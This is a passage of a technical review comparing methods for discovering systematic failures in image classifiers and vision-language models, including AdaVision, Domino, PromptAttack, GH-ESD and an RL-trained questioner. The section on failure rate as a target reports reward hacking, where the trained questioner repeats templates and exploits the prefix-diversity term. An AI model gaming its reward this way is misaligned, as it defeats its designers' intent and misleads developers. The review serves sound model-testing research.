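ResNet-50 is an older and weaker classifier. AdaVision's failure rates are 2.2 to 3.9 times Domino's. The first row, which covers ordinary pictures of the same objects, is the fairest baseline because its images also come from LAION-5B. Domino's failure rates were higher than that baseline by about 6 or 7 percentage points for ViT-H/14 and 5 to 10 for ResNet-50. AdaVision's were higher by 27 and 41 points, respectively.

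Many of Domino's descriptions were also unusable. Gao and colleagues judged 61.6% of the BERT descriptions and 33.3% of the OFA ones incoherent because they made no sense or didn't mention the object. One group of sandals was described as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Two groups of lemons were given phrases about Liz Lemon, a television character, and the description of another mentioned the comedy character Keith Lemon together with David Bowie. The OFA captions read better but often described the wrong thing, such as three mops and a bucket for a group of brooms.

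### How fair the comparison was

AdaVision's topics were selected for having the most failures, which would normally exaggerate their failure rates. Gao and colleagues avoided most of this exaggeration by scoring the topics on fresh images. Domino also selects its groups, keeping five of 25 candidates per class. AdaVision's topics were evidently real groups, since fine-tuning ViT-H/14 on 20 images from each of the 30 topics raised its accuracy on fresh images of those topics from 72.6% to 91.2%.

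The source of the images may have given AdaVision more of an advantage. Its users tried out their phrases by searching LAION-5B with CLIP, and Gao and colleagues scored the phrases with the same kind of search, so users already knew that their phrases could bring up difficult pictures. Domino formed its groups on ImageNet, and its descriptions of them hadn't been tested with that search before scoring. Gao and colleagues couldn't find any related images for three of its coherent descriptions, including one about a primate and a broom.

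Domino also had little data to work with. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 images per class, and ViT-H/14, with an error rate of 11.47%, gets about six of them wrong. Splitting 50 images into 25 candidate groups leaves an average of two per group. With the setting recommended in Domino's original paper, Gao and colleagues got groups containing no errors, so they had to increase the weight on errors. The comparison is arguably unfair to Domino, though AdaVision was built for situations with this little data.

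The averages also cover different mixtures of objects. AdaVision's average weights the six classes equally. Gao and colleagues scored only the coherent descriptions, and none of the BERT descriptions qualified for sandals with ViT-H/14 or for lemons with ResNet-50. If sandals are unusually hard for ViT-H/14, leaving them out would make Domino's groups look easier than they were. This could shift the figures by a few points but is unlikely to close a 20-point gap.

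One of the authors used AdaVision to test the candle and wine bottle classes, so 10 of the 30 topics came from someone who knew the tool very well. The author kept to the same 20-minute limit and hadn't tested ViT-H/14 on those classes before. A separate average for the 20 topics found by outside users would show whether the author's familiarity with the tool affected the results.

The ResNet-50 column favours Domino, if anything, because Gao and colleagues ran Domino afresh on ResNet-50 but reused the AdaVision topics that people had found on ViT-H/14. ResNet-50 still failed on more than half of the images from those topics. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse topics on another model, and it suggests that many of them are hard for ImageNet classifiers in general, not just for ViT-H/14. Several topics, such as "lemon clipart" and "toy banana", depart from the ordinary photographs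 that make up most of ImageNet. A developer whose product will never receive such images could reasonably ignore those topics.

### Later evidence on Domino

An independent study, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), suggests that Domino's clusters are better than its descriptions. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of images and wrote down where they thought an object detection model was failing. Some groups came from Domino, some from another clustering method called PlaneSpot, and some were random errors. The students didn't know which were which. The researchers then collected new images matching each hypothesis and counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

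Johnson and colleagues found enough images to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses. Of those based on Domino's clusters, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, though only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Since people who looked at Domino's clusters usually worked out something true about the model, part of AdaVision's lead probably came from the automatic descriptions, which lost information that the clusters contained. But Johnson and colleagues also gave Domino much more to work with, by using a weaker model and running Domino on three-quarters of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A better test, which neither study ran, would give one group of people 20 minutes with Domino's clusters and another group 20 minutes with AdaVision, on the same model.

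The students' answers are also relevant to how far to trust the name that a user gives an AdaVision folder. Three students saw each group, and all three described the same thing for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. Hypotheses that fitted more of the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct. Among those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures shown, 60% were correct, about the same as for all hypotheses from the two methods. The fact that most pictures in a folder fit its name is therefore little evidence that the name is right. AdaVision at least lets the user search for the name again and see whether the failures continue, which the students couldn't do.

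Domino also did better in a later comparison in *LLM as Dataset Analyst* (Luo, An and colleagues, 2024), which followed Gao and colleagues' way of scoring. Across six broad categories (boats, birds, cars, cats, dogs and trucks), Domino's topics had an average error rate of 43.44%, compared with 23.42% for a general prompt, and Domino's rate was higher in every category. Topics that GPT suggested reached only 28.53%, so asking a language model for difficult situations wasn't enough. The paper's own method, which captions a dataset's images and has a language model organise the captions, scored slightly higher than Domino, at 47.39%.

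Broad categories may suit Domino because they contain more images and more errors to cluster. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because images retrieved with a general phrase were easier than ImageNet's own in the earlier experiment but much harder here (23.42% against 6.72%). Luo and colleagues, who didn't include AdaVision, also found that Domino's descriptions tended to lose their meaning or leave out the object.

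Some newer automatic methods avoid nonsensical descriptions by choosing the descriptions before searching for failures. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) have GPT tag every image with attributes such as lighting, background clutter and whether something hides part of the object, then search for combinations of tags on which the target model does badly. This gives every group a readable description, but it can produce a great many groups. The method returned 1,086 for one small classifier and five classes of bear. Somebody still has to decide which of them matter, as an AdaVision user does by choosing what to test. Chen, Zhao and Xu didn't run AdaVision either. They say fair comparisons are difficult because methods of this kind work so differently, and they call for a standard benchmark.

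## Automated tests written as text prompts: PromptAttack and related pipelines

Image generators make it easier to automate the grading that an AdaVision user does by hand. If a program asks a generator for a photograph of a fly, the prompt supplies the correct label, so the program can grade the target model automatically, as long as the generator really drew a fly. The program still needs hypotheses to write into its prompts, which can come from the target model's errors, a table of conditions or a language model.

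### Captioning the errors

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) describes a system that forms hypotheses from a vision model's errors. The system uses Imagen to generate images and Flamingo to caption them.

1. Imagen draws many images from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and the system records how often the target model gets them wrong.
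2. The system sorts the errors by the wrong label and groups those that look alike.
3. Flamingo describes the images in each group in short sentences, and the system keeps the sentences that best fit the whole group.
4. Imagen draws new images from that description, and the system compares the failure rate on them with the rate for the plain prompt.
5. The system tries each sentence separately, then drops adjectives, to find the shortest description that still causes failures.

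One caption described a fly in focus on a yellow flower against a blurred green background, and the system shortened this to "it is on a flower". Step 4 checks every description with new tests, so a bad one wastes images but rarely leads to a false finding.

This is a closed loop, because the model's errors determine which descriptions the system tests. However, the loop ends after one round, since the system doesn't caption the new failures from step 4.

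Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 classifier on three classes picked at random. For each class they chose by hand one wrong label to look into:

| Class and added condition | Any error | One chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | chain-link fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

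The increases are large, but some of the rates are tiny. With a green background, ResNet-50 mistakes a Persian cat for a snow leopard about once in 31,000 images, which few developers would worry about. Measuring such rates also takes many images, because the system kept generating them until it had 20 examples of the chosen mistake. For Persian cats with the plain prompt, that took 9.1 million images.

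Two vision transformers that are more accurate than ResNet-50 also mistook flies on flowers for bees, but much less often. Placing the fly on a flower raised the rate of "bee" predictions from 0.0002% to 0.023% for ViT-B/32 and to 0.0027% for ViT-B/8.

Across another 36 pairs of right and wrong labels, the rate of the chosen mistake ranged from 0.047% to 75%, with a median of about 2%. These rates count only the model's top answer, a stricter standard for the model than the one used in the table. The highest rate was for white envelopes with a red dot, which ResNet-50 classified as ping-pong balls.

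To test whether these failures also happen on real photographs, Wiles and colleagues downloaded 100 Google images for each of the 36 descriptions and ran five ResNet-50s on them. Some failures carried over. The models called 10.3% of flying robins hummingbirds, compared with 1.1% of robins in general. But for 30 of the 36 pairs, the models never made the chosen mistake on the real photographs, with or without the added condition. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 images were too few. That is plausible for a mistake with a 1% rate, but six of the 30 had rates above 10% on generated images. The models mistook 75% of the generated envelopes for ping-pong balls, and at that rate one would expect dozens of such mistakes in 100 photographs. Either Google's results didn't match the descriptions or some of these failures occur mainly on images generated by Imagen.

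Imagen's images also don't match how often things occur in the real world. About 9% of the crayfish it generated were blue, compared with perhaps one in 10,000 real crayfish. The system will therefore tend to find problems with blue crayfish and miss problems with scenes that Imagen rarely generates.

Wiles and colleagues also ran a larger version, starting from captions of 7,500 photographs known to be hard for classifiers. It produced 12,332 images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start also misclassified 78% of them. Training a vision transformer on four-fifths of a similar set made for it raised its accuracy on the remaining fifth from 5.6% to 88.1% and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The training may have fixed real weaknesses, or the model may have learned what Imagen's pictures look like. A test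 on real photographs of the same scenes would help distinguish these explanations.

### Comparing the failure rates with AdaVision's

Gao and colleagues wrote that the failure rates of AdaVision's topics were orders of magnitude higher than those of Wiles and colleagues. The arithmetic is right, at least for the rates of single wrong labels. ResNet-50 failed on 56.93% of the images from AdaVision's topics, compared with 0.0032% to 1.73% for the three chosen mistakes in the table. But those percentages measure different things:

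| | Wiles and colleagues | AdaVision |
|---|---|---|
| Images | drawn by Imagen | retrieved from LAION-5B |
| What counts as any error | top three answers all wrong, and none closely related to the right one | answer names nothing in the image |
| ResNet-50, plain prompt | 0.11–0.93% | 15.7% |
| ResNet-50, groups found | 0.64–6.31% | 56.93% |
| Increase | 6 to 9 times | 3.6 times |

The any-error rates are fairer to compare because they count every mistake, including a fly mistaken for a spider, and not only a fly mistaken for a bee. AdaVision's any-error rate is still 9 to 89 times higher. However, its rate on plain prompts is also far higher, because Imagen's pictures are easy to classify. ResNet-50's error rates on ImageNet photographs of Persian cats, flies and crayfish are 16%, 8% and 18%. Wiles and colleagues think that Imagen generates more typical, conservative pictures of each object.

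The automated system did better relative to the plain prompt, while AdaVision did better in percentage points. I would put little weight on either result, because the classes also differ. A proper comparison would use the descriptions from Wiles and colleagues to retrieve photographs from LAION-5B, then mark them by AdaVision's rule. For now, the gap reflects differences in the images and the marking more than differences in how well the methods find weaknesses.

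### PromptAttack's table of conditions

If a prompt asks only for "a car", the target model may hardly be tested on some kinds of car, because the image generator rarely produces them. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. They defined 100 kinds of car from five colours, five backgrounds and four body types, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to generate 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car." The rarest kind made up less than 0.01% of the images. When the prompts named each kind equally often, every kind made up at least 0.5%, compared with 1% in an even split.

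PromptAttack puts the test conditions into the text prompt. An expert lists the dimensions along which images can vary and the possible values of each. For minivans, the dimensions were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. PromptAttack inserts one value of each into a template, generates 16 images per combination and records the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class for each image. It then ranks the combinations by their median probability, lowest first. To look for a particular mistake, it instead ranks them by the median probability of that wrong class.

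With the median, two or three images in which the generator omitted the minivan can't put a harmless combination at the top. But the median also misses failures that affect a minority of images. If the classifier is confidently wrong on five of 16 images and confidently right on the other 11, the median won't show the failure.

PromptAttack is an open-loop method. It lists the combinations before testing anything and uses the target model's results only to rank them. A tester can therefore run several classifiers on exactly the same images.

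### Choosing which combinations to test

The number of combinations grows very quickly. Six dimensions with five values each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, or 250,000 images at 16 per combination. Yet 25 combinations are enough to include every pair of values. Number the values of each dimension from 0 to 4. Let $a$ and $b$ each run from 0 to 4, and give the six dimensions the values

$$b,\quad a,\quad a+b,\quad a+2b,\quad a+3b,\quad a+4b \pmod 5$$

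where "mod 5" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5. Any two of these six numbers are enough to work out $a$ and $b$, so no two of the 25 combinations agree on the same two dimensions. Two dimensions have only $5 \times 5 = 25$ pairs of values, so the list must contain all of them. It also can't be any shorter.

Software testers call such a list a covering array. The solution above depends on the numbers involved. According to NIST, the US standards agency, nobody knows the length of the shortest possible list in the general case.

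Covering every pair leaves out most combinations of three values. Any three dimensions have 125 possible triples, and a list of 25 combinations can include only 25 of them. If a classifier fails only on minivans that are orange, seen from behind and in snow, a pairwise list has a one in five chance of containing that triple. Covering all triples takes 125 combinations in this example. A pairwise list also makes failures hard to explain, because each combination contains 15 pairs that appear nowhere else in the list. If one combination fails, the tester needs more tests to find out which pair or single value caused the failure.

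How much this matters depends on how many conditions a typical failure needs. For ordinary software, NIST reports that one or two conditions cause most failures, and that failures needing more conditions are progressively rarer. In one web server, according to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), a single condition triggered about 40% of the failures, two conditions another 30%, and three or fewer almost 90%. Vision models may not follow the same pattern. A software fault usually appears every time its conditions are met, while a classifier fails on some share of the images, and that share can rise gradually as conditions are added.

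Metzen and colleagues tested every combination of values from any three dimensions at least once. Their five minivan dimensions have 18,720 full combinations, and PromptAttack tested 1,230 of them. This is close to the minimum, because the three largest dimensions (15 backgrounds, 13 colours and 6 kinds of weather) have 1,170 triples, each of which needs a separate full combination. With 16 images per full combination, the test used 19,680 images.

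*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) describes DrML, a system that tests classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input by feeding them the embedding of a sentence instead of a picture. Because it needs no images, DrML can test long lists of combinations with very little work. However, it is an open loop, and it only works for classifiers built on an embedding space that text and images share.

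### The test with planted errors

The weaknesses of a real classifier aren't known in advance, so it is hard to tell what a search has missed. Metzen and colleagues therefore planted known errors in a classifier they built from CLIP, which labels an image "car" or "truck" according to which phrase its embedding is closer to. To plant an error on red vans in forests, for example, they added three phrases, one for red cars, one for forest backgrounds and one for vans. The classifier takes the image's lowest similarity to the three, so only an image that matches all of them scores high, and a high score pushes the answer towards "truck". This requires no training, and a tester can plant a new error just by changing the phrases.

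They planted 20 such errors, one at a time, among the 100 kinds of car. With 16 or more images per kind, PromptAttack ranked the kind with the planted error at or very near the top. The choice of generator mattered more than image quality. PromptAttack did far better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with two newer versions, in which the car's colour leaked into the background. It still worked when the generator stopped after five steps and produced visibly poor pictures.

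This is good evidence that PromptAttack can recognise a bad combination when it tests one. The test was fairly easy, though, because every planted error combined one colour, one background and one body type, which is exactly the kind of combination PromptAttack lists, and PromptAttack tested all 100 kinds. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about errors that depend on something missing from the table, or about what happens when a covering array skips the combination that matters. Metzen and colleagues also used the benchmark to choose their settings.

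### Minivans mistaken for snowplows

Metzen and colleagues then ran PromptAttack on five ImageNet classifiers. In the most striking result, VGG16, an older classifier, labeled 25% of the images generated from the prompt "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest" as snowplows, and ViT-B/16 did so for 30% of 1,000 images. Changing only one of these conditions from an ordinary minivan picture did not cause ViT-B/16 to make this error. An analysis of variance over all the combinations found that at least three dimensions are needed to explain most of the variation in the "snowplow" scores, so a test list designed to cover only pairs of conditions could easily have missed this failure. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often photographed in snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the fact that the minivan has no plow.

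ConvNeXt-B, a newer classifier, classified only 1% of the same pictures as snowplows. Metzen and colleagues take this as a sign that the pictures do show minivans, which seems right. But they also found 16 real photographs in LAION-5B that fit the prompt, and ConvNeXt-B misclassified 6 of them as snowplows. Sixteen hand-picked photographs are too few to give a precise rate, but 6 errors are far more than a true rate of 1% would produce. A developer who had relied on the generated pictures would have wrongly concluded that ConvNeXt-B rarely makes this mistake.

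The generated pictures don't always match their prompts. ViT-L/32 often misclassified minivans as pickups when the prompt asked for a front view "in front of sunny people", but many of those pictures contain no people. The generator also mostly drew "lightning" as a well-lit scene. In such cases PromptAttack has found pictures that fool the classifier, but the prompt is a wrong hypothesis about why they fool it, or even about which pictures do.

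Metzen and colleagues also tested two classifiers on generated pictures of people, varying age, gender, region, hair and background and comparing only the scores for "homo" and "ape". For the worst group, older African men with long hair, one classifier scored "ape" above "homo" on up to 25% of the images. The other classifier's worst groups were mostly young Arab women. They caution that the generated men looked much alike, so the failure probably affects a narrower group than the prompt describes. It would still be a serious problem in any product, and few testers would have thought to try that combination.

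### GH-ESD's list from a language model

PromptAttack needs an expert to write the table, while GH-ESD gets its list from a language model. Zhang and colleagues at Apple built GH-ESD for object detectors and for segmentation models, which outline objects pixel by pixel. It searches labelled photographs that the developer already has instead of generating images.

GH-ESD gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a short description of the task and asks for every reason a model might fail at it, such as the object, background, image quality or camera. For each reason, Gemini writes two types of prompt. A "search" prompt is already a specific hypothesis, such as "bicycle at night". A "cluster" prompt names an attribute with many possible values, such as the colour of a cat. For each cluster prompt, a VLM describes the attribute in a sample of the photographs, and the language model turns the resulting values into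 further hypotheses.

The next step ties each hypothesis to particular objects, which is what Zhang and colleagues mean by grounding. GH-ESD shows the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B a photograph with the position of one object and asks whether the hypothesis is true of it. The VLM's preference for "yes" over "no" gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

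Here $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the numbers the VLM computes for "yes" and "no" before choosing one. Asking the VLM to state a score directly worked about half as well. Scoring single objects also matters because a street photograph may contain ten bicycles the detector found and one it missed. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the ten best matches were correct when GH-ESD scored each face, and six when it scored whole images.

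GH-ESD tests whether errors become more common as the score rises. It keeps the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them, and fits a line of error against score within a window that slides along the sorted list. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. A slope of 0.2 means that errors become 10 percentage points more common as the score rises from 0.5 to 1. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this check, but "very distant cars" failed it.

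Picking the steepest of many lines is risky, since noisy data will often slope upwards over some short stretch. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which is much less prone to this problem. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was almost the same (0.78 instead of 0.77).

The benchmark built to evaluate GH-ESD contains about 12,000 photographs. Three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model and described 42 systematic failures, and annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the objects that matched those descriptions. On the detection half of the benchmark, 73% of GH-ESD's top ten matches for each failure were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2, the tagging method of Chen, Zhao and Xu. For the top five matches, the figures were 78% and 77% when both methods used Gemini. GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses covered 90%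 of the known failures, while HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations covered 71%. However, Gemini judged which hypotheses matched the known failures, and it had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses.

Most of the performance came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses written from the task description alone got 62% of the top ten right, those drawn from the photographs got 21%, and both together got 73%.

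The benchmark probably makes the verification step look more accurate than it would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' outputs with the correct answers wherever an error didn't belong to one of the 42 failures. This left few stray errors that could make a false hypothesis appear true, whereas a real detector makes many.

The repair experiment also probably overstates the benefit of targeted training. Training a bicycle detector with extra weight on images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person" raised its mean average precision from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary extra training raised it to 28.6. But the weighted training used a learning rate five times higher, which could account for some of the difference.

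### Following up a surprise

Lists like these give breadth. PromptAttack and GH-ESD test the dull conditions that an AdaVision user might skip, and they keep testing after the first interesting failure. But both are open loops, so a result can't add anything to the list. An error that fits none of GH-ESD's hypotheses stays unexplained, and Zhang and colleagues name adaptive expansion of the hypotheses as future work. When the "sunny people" pictures turned out to have no people in them, the obvious next step was to look at what they did contain and write a new prompt, which PromptAttack can't do.

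The system of Wiles and colleagues can follow up its first errors but does not search beyond them. For Persian cats, it settled on a description with a green background. Wiles and colleagues noticed that the classifier confused cats with wild animals more often outdoors, and also tried a prompt with the cat walking in snow, which Imagen would rarely generate unless prompted. That prompt had an overall failure rate of 8.15%, almost 13 times the rate for the description the system had found.

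## A question-asking model trained to find errors

Testing with a fixed list of prompts leaves no way to follow up a surprising failure, and a person has time to follow up only a few. In April 2026, Jain and colleagues published a system that trains a model to follow up such failures. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make highly rewarded outputs more likely.

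The system has three VLMs. The questioner writes a question about a photograph, and the target model answers it. A verifier then judges whether the question was valid, meaning that it made sense and could be answered from the picture, and whether the answer was right. Only the questioner is trained on these verdicts.

The loop is closed, but nobody can read its hypotheses the way they can read those in Hashmi and colleagues' catalogue. If the target model often miscounts birds, the questioner just becomes more likely to ask for counts. To find out what the questioner has learned, Jain and colleagues later cluster its questions into named skills, such as "negation processing" and "traffic sign recognition". One question can require several skills.

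### The reward for one question

The questioner's reward for a question is

$$R = \begin{cases} \lambda\left(\delta_{\text{sem}} + \dfrac{1}{1+n}\right) & \text{if the question is valid and the answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the question is valid and the answer is right} \\ -P_Q & \text{if the question is invalid} \end{cases}$$

The scale $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward for a failure. The semantic diversity $\delta_{\text{sem}}$ is higher when the question differs more in meaning from other questions. The count $n$ is how many times the questioner has already used the same prefix (the question's first two words), so the fraction rewards lexical diversity (varied wording). $P_Q$ is the penalty for an invalid question.

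Suppose the questioner is given a photograph of a street and asks, "How many birds are on the wire?" The semantic diversity is 0.4, and four earlier questions began with "How many", so the fraction is 1/(1+4) = 0.2. The questioner's reward is 0.6 times $\lambda$ if the target model miscounts the birds and zero if it counts them correctly. If there is no wire, the verifier should mark the question invalid, and the questioner receives the penalty.

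The fraction reduces the reward for a successful opening each time the questioner uses it. Suppose "How many" questions always fool the target model. After 99 earlier uses, the next one earns 0.41 times $\lambda$. A question with a new opening and the same semantic diversity would earn 1.4 times $\lambda$ if it fooled the model, so its expected reward is higher as long as it succeeds more than 29% of the time.

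Jain and colleagues train the questioner with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

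The questioner therefore learns nothing from a group in which every question earned the same reward. This is a problem when the target model is strong. If it fails on 2% of questions, a group of eight valid questions will contain no failures about 85% of the time, and all eight will earn zero. The questioner can still learn to avoid invalid questions, but it will learn little about where the failures are.

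### ConMe and the main results

One of the methods that Jain and colleagues compared with theirs is ConMe, short for "Confuse Me", which prompts a model in two turns and trains nothing. In the original version, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *ConMe*, used GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, to expose the weaknesses of four smaller VLMs:

1. GPT-4V and the four smaller models each describe an image.
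2. GPT-4V reads all the descriptions and writes about ten questions on details that the smaller models missed, with right and wrong answers.
3. The smaller models answer, both by choosing between two options and in their own words.
4. GPT-4V reads their free answers and writes harder questions.
5. The pipeline discards every question that all four models get right.

The resulting benchmark has 24,347 questions on 919 images. The four smaller models scored 54–59% on it, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 83–91% on SugarCrepe, the older benchmark that supplied the images. Part of this drop was inevitable, because step 5 keeps only questions that at least one of the four got wrong. The better guide is the drop for two models that played no part in the pipeline, which was 12 and 15 percentage points, compared with about 31 for the four. This is still substantial, so ConMe did find questions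 that are hard for VLMs in general. GPT-4V itself got 20% of the questions wrong, but it did about as well on 1,000 questions that Huang and colleagues had checked by hand, which suggests that a faulty answer key was not the reason.

ConMe responds to the target models' answers only once, while a trained questioner can keep adapting. Jain and colleagues tested both on 1,000 photographs from COCO. Their main target model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open VLM from Alibaba with 3 billion parameters, and the questioner started as a copy of the same model. After the questioner was trained with reinforcement learning, the target model answered 47.58% of its valid questions wrongly, compared with 39.89% for ConMe and 32.20% for the untrained questioner.

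The trained questioner also covered more skills, 126 compared with 109 for the untrained questioner, the highest of the baselines. Training therefore raised the failure rate a lot but the number of skills only modestly. These counts are somewhat uncertain, since the paper gives both 126 and 131 for what seems to be the same questioner, perhaps because the number depends on how one clusters the questions.

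Questions about numbers and actions caused many failures early in training and fewer later, while questions about cultural symbols and physical reasoning came up only late. Materials and textures caused failures throughout. The questions also became more intricate. One asked for a traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Answering it takes several steps, but "south-west" is also an odd way to describe a position in a photograph, so a wrong answer to such a question could reflect the wording as much as the model's vision. On average, the questions were only slightly more complex than the baseline's, with 3.30 skills per question compared with 3.10.

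### Why failure rate alone is a bad target

To see what each part of the reward contributes, Jain and colleagues retrained the questioner with parts removed. In this table, lexical diversity is their measure of how varied the questions' openings are.

| Reward | Valid questions | Failure rate | Lexical diversity | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 83.44% | 47.58% | 0.53 | 131 |
| No penalty for invalid questions | 75.82% | 47.47% | 0.56 | 118 |
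| No lexical term | 87.18% | 56.54% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Neither diversity term | 89.67% | 66.70% | 0.16 | 105 |

The last version of the questioner made the target model fail most often by far, and it also wrote the most valid questions. But it did this by reusing a few templates, such as "How many...", that the target model was already known to get wrong. Jain and colleagues call this reward hacking because the questioner earned a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

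The questioner was doing what it was rewarded for. If every failure earns the same reward, the best strategy is to find the single most reliable weakness and keep asking about it. A thousand such questions might produce 667 failures, and a developer would learn only that the model can't count. A questioner trained with the full reward would produce about 476 failures from the same number of questions, but they would point to many more things to fix. The same applies to any loop scored by its number of failures, including one steered by a person, which is why the failure totals in AdaVision's first experiment were hard to interpret.

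The semantic term didn't prevent the collapse on its own. The version without the lexical term had the highest semantic diversity of the four, yet its openings were almost as repetitive as those of the version with neither term. This makes sense because "How many birds are there?" and "How many forks are there?" have quite different meanings but test the same weakness.

The questioner could also exploit the lexical term. When Jain and colleagues defined the prefix as one word instead of two, the questioner changed the first word and kept the same structure. Lexical diversity fell to 0.16, and the failure rate rose to 63.98%. A four-word prefix also did worse than two words, with a lexical diversity of 0.32 and 109 skills. Two words happened to work for English questions like these, and someone building a similar loop would have to read the questions to look for new loopholes.

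The full reward favors varied openings, so its high lexical diversity is weak evidence that it finds varied failures. The number of skills is better evidence because skills aren't part of the reward. Removing the diversity terms lowered that number from 131 to 105, a much smaller drop than in lexical diversity. The collapse may have been mainly in the wording, or the number of skills may be a poor measure of collapse, since a questioner that asks 900 counting questions and 100 assorted ones would still cover many skills. The share of failures under the most common skill would distinguish between these explanations.

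The training algorithm may also contribute to the problem. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that a VLM's lines of reasoning become more alike during GRPO training. When the trained model failed a problem repeatedly, its attempts all lay in a narrow region that contained no correct solution. The experiment tested models that answer questions, but a model trained the same way to write them would plausibly lose variety too, even with a sensible reward.

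*RISE* (2026) avoids rewarding failure at all. It also trains a questioner, in order to produce practice questions for another VLM, the solver. The solver answers each question several times, and $c$ is the share of its responses that give the most common answer. The questioner's reward for difficulty is

$$d = \min(c,\ 1-c)$$

This term is largest when half of the responses agree, and zero when they all do. The reward also has terms for validity and for balance between skills. Medium difficulty is a good target for training because the solver can sometimes succeed. It has a serious flaw for finding systematic failures, because a solver that gives the same wrong answer every time has $c = 1$, so the question earns nothing for difficulty. Discovering that a model always calls a snowy stop sign a billboard would be valuable, but this reward would steer the questioner away from asking about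 it.

### How far to trust the verdicts

The verifier's mistakes matter more in this loop than they would in a fixed test. If a verifier wrongly fails some answers at random, every method's failure rate rises by a similar amount and their ranking stays the same. But reinforcement learning pushes the questioner towards whatever the verifier marks as a failure. If the verifier wrongly fails answers about reflections, for example, the questioner will learn to ask about reflections.

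Jain and colleagues checked the automatic verdicts against those of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. People agreed with them on 80% of questions about validity and 75% about failure. Jain and colleagues take this as confirmation that the failures are real and that the ranking of methods holds. It is some reassurance, but when about half of the answers fail, coin tosses would agree with people about half of the time, so 75% leaves a lot of room for error. The gap between the trained questioner and ConMe is less than 8 percentage points. (Some of the disagreement is presumably the workers' fault, since intricate questions are hard for people as well.)

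More recently, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 VLMs as judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, giving each an image, a question and a proposed answer, but not the correct answer. Gemini 3 Flash, which Jain and colleagues used as their evaluator, rejected only 40.6% of the wrong answers and 6.1% of the right ones. A judge with these error rates would miss many failures but report few false ones, which is the safer way to err for a tool that reports failures.

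Those rates can't apply directly to the questioner's results. If Gemini 3 Flash rejected 40.6% of wrong answers, the measured failure rate could be at most 40.6%, even for a target model that got everything wrong, but Jain and colleagues report 47.58%. The likely reason is that a small model's errors on everyday photographs are easier to spot than the wrong answers Cai and colleagues used, which came from a stronger model and involved medical images, charts and questions chosen to provoke false claims.

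Other judges make the more dangerous error of rejecting right answers. In the same test, Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger open VLM, rejected 27.4% of them. With that judge, a questioner could be rewarded for over a quarter of its questions even if the target model never made a mistake, and training would raise that share. Human judges, like those in FuzzingRL's evaluation, are slower but much safer.

The other big limitation is that the images never change. The questioner chooses what to ask about a photograph but can't choose the photograph, edit it or request another. If the target model miscounts birds on a wire, the questioner can't remove half of the birds or make the grey sky blue to see whether the count improves. The questioner is therefore well suited to finding kinds of question that a VLM handles badly, but poorly suited to finding visual conditions that cause errors, such as snow. A set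 of 1,000 everyday photographs may not contain a single snow-covered stop sign, in which case the questioner can't test whether the target model recognises one.

### Larger questioners and newer targets

Jain and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter questioner and two more target models. They compared reinforcement learning with expert iteration, a simpler method in which the questioner writes many questions and is trained to imitate the successful ones. The table gives the failure rate for each pairing, with the number of skills in brackets.

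| Questioner | Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Reinforcement learning | 47.58% (131) | 44.55% (97) | 29.37% (100) |
| 3B | Expert iteration | 38.36% (94) | 28.73% (95) | 23.67% (94) |
| 7B | Reinforcement learning | 48.47% (102) | 54.25% (88) | 38.97% (105) |
| 7B | Expert iteration | 40.69% (107) | 31.46% (95) | 26.76% (100) |

Reinforcement learning produced a higher failure rate than expert iteration in all six pairings, by 6 to 23 percentage points. This is probably the most solid result in the paper. Expert iteration's lexical diversity stayed around 0.2, meaning it reused its openings heavily, so more varied questions can't explain its lower failure rate.

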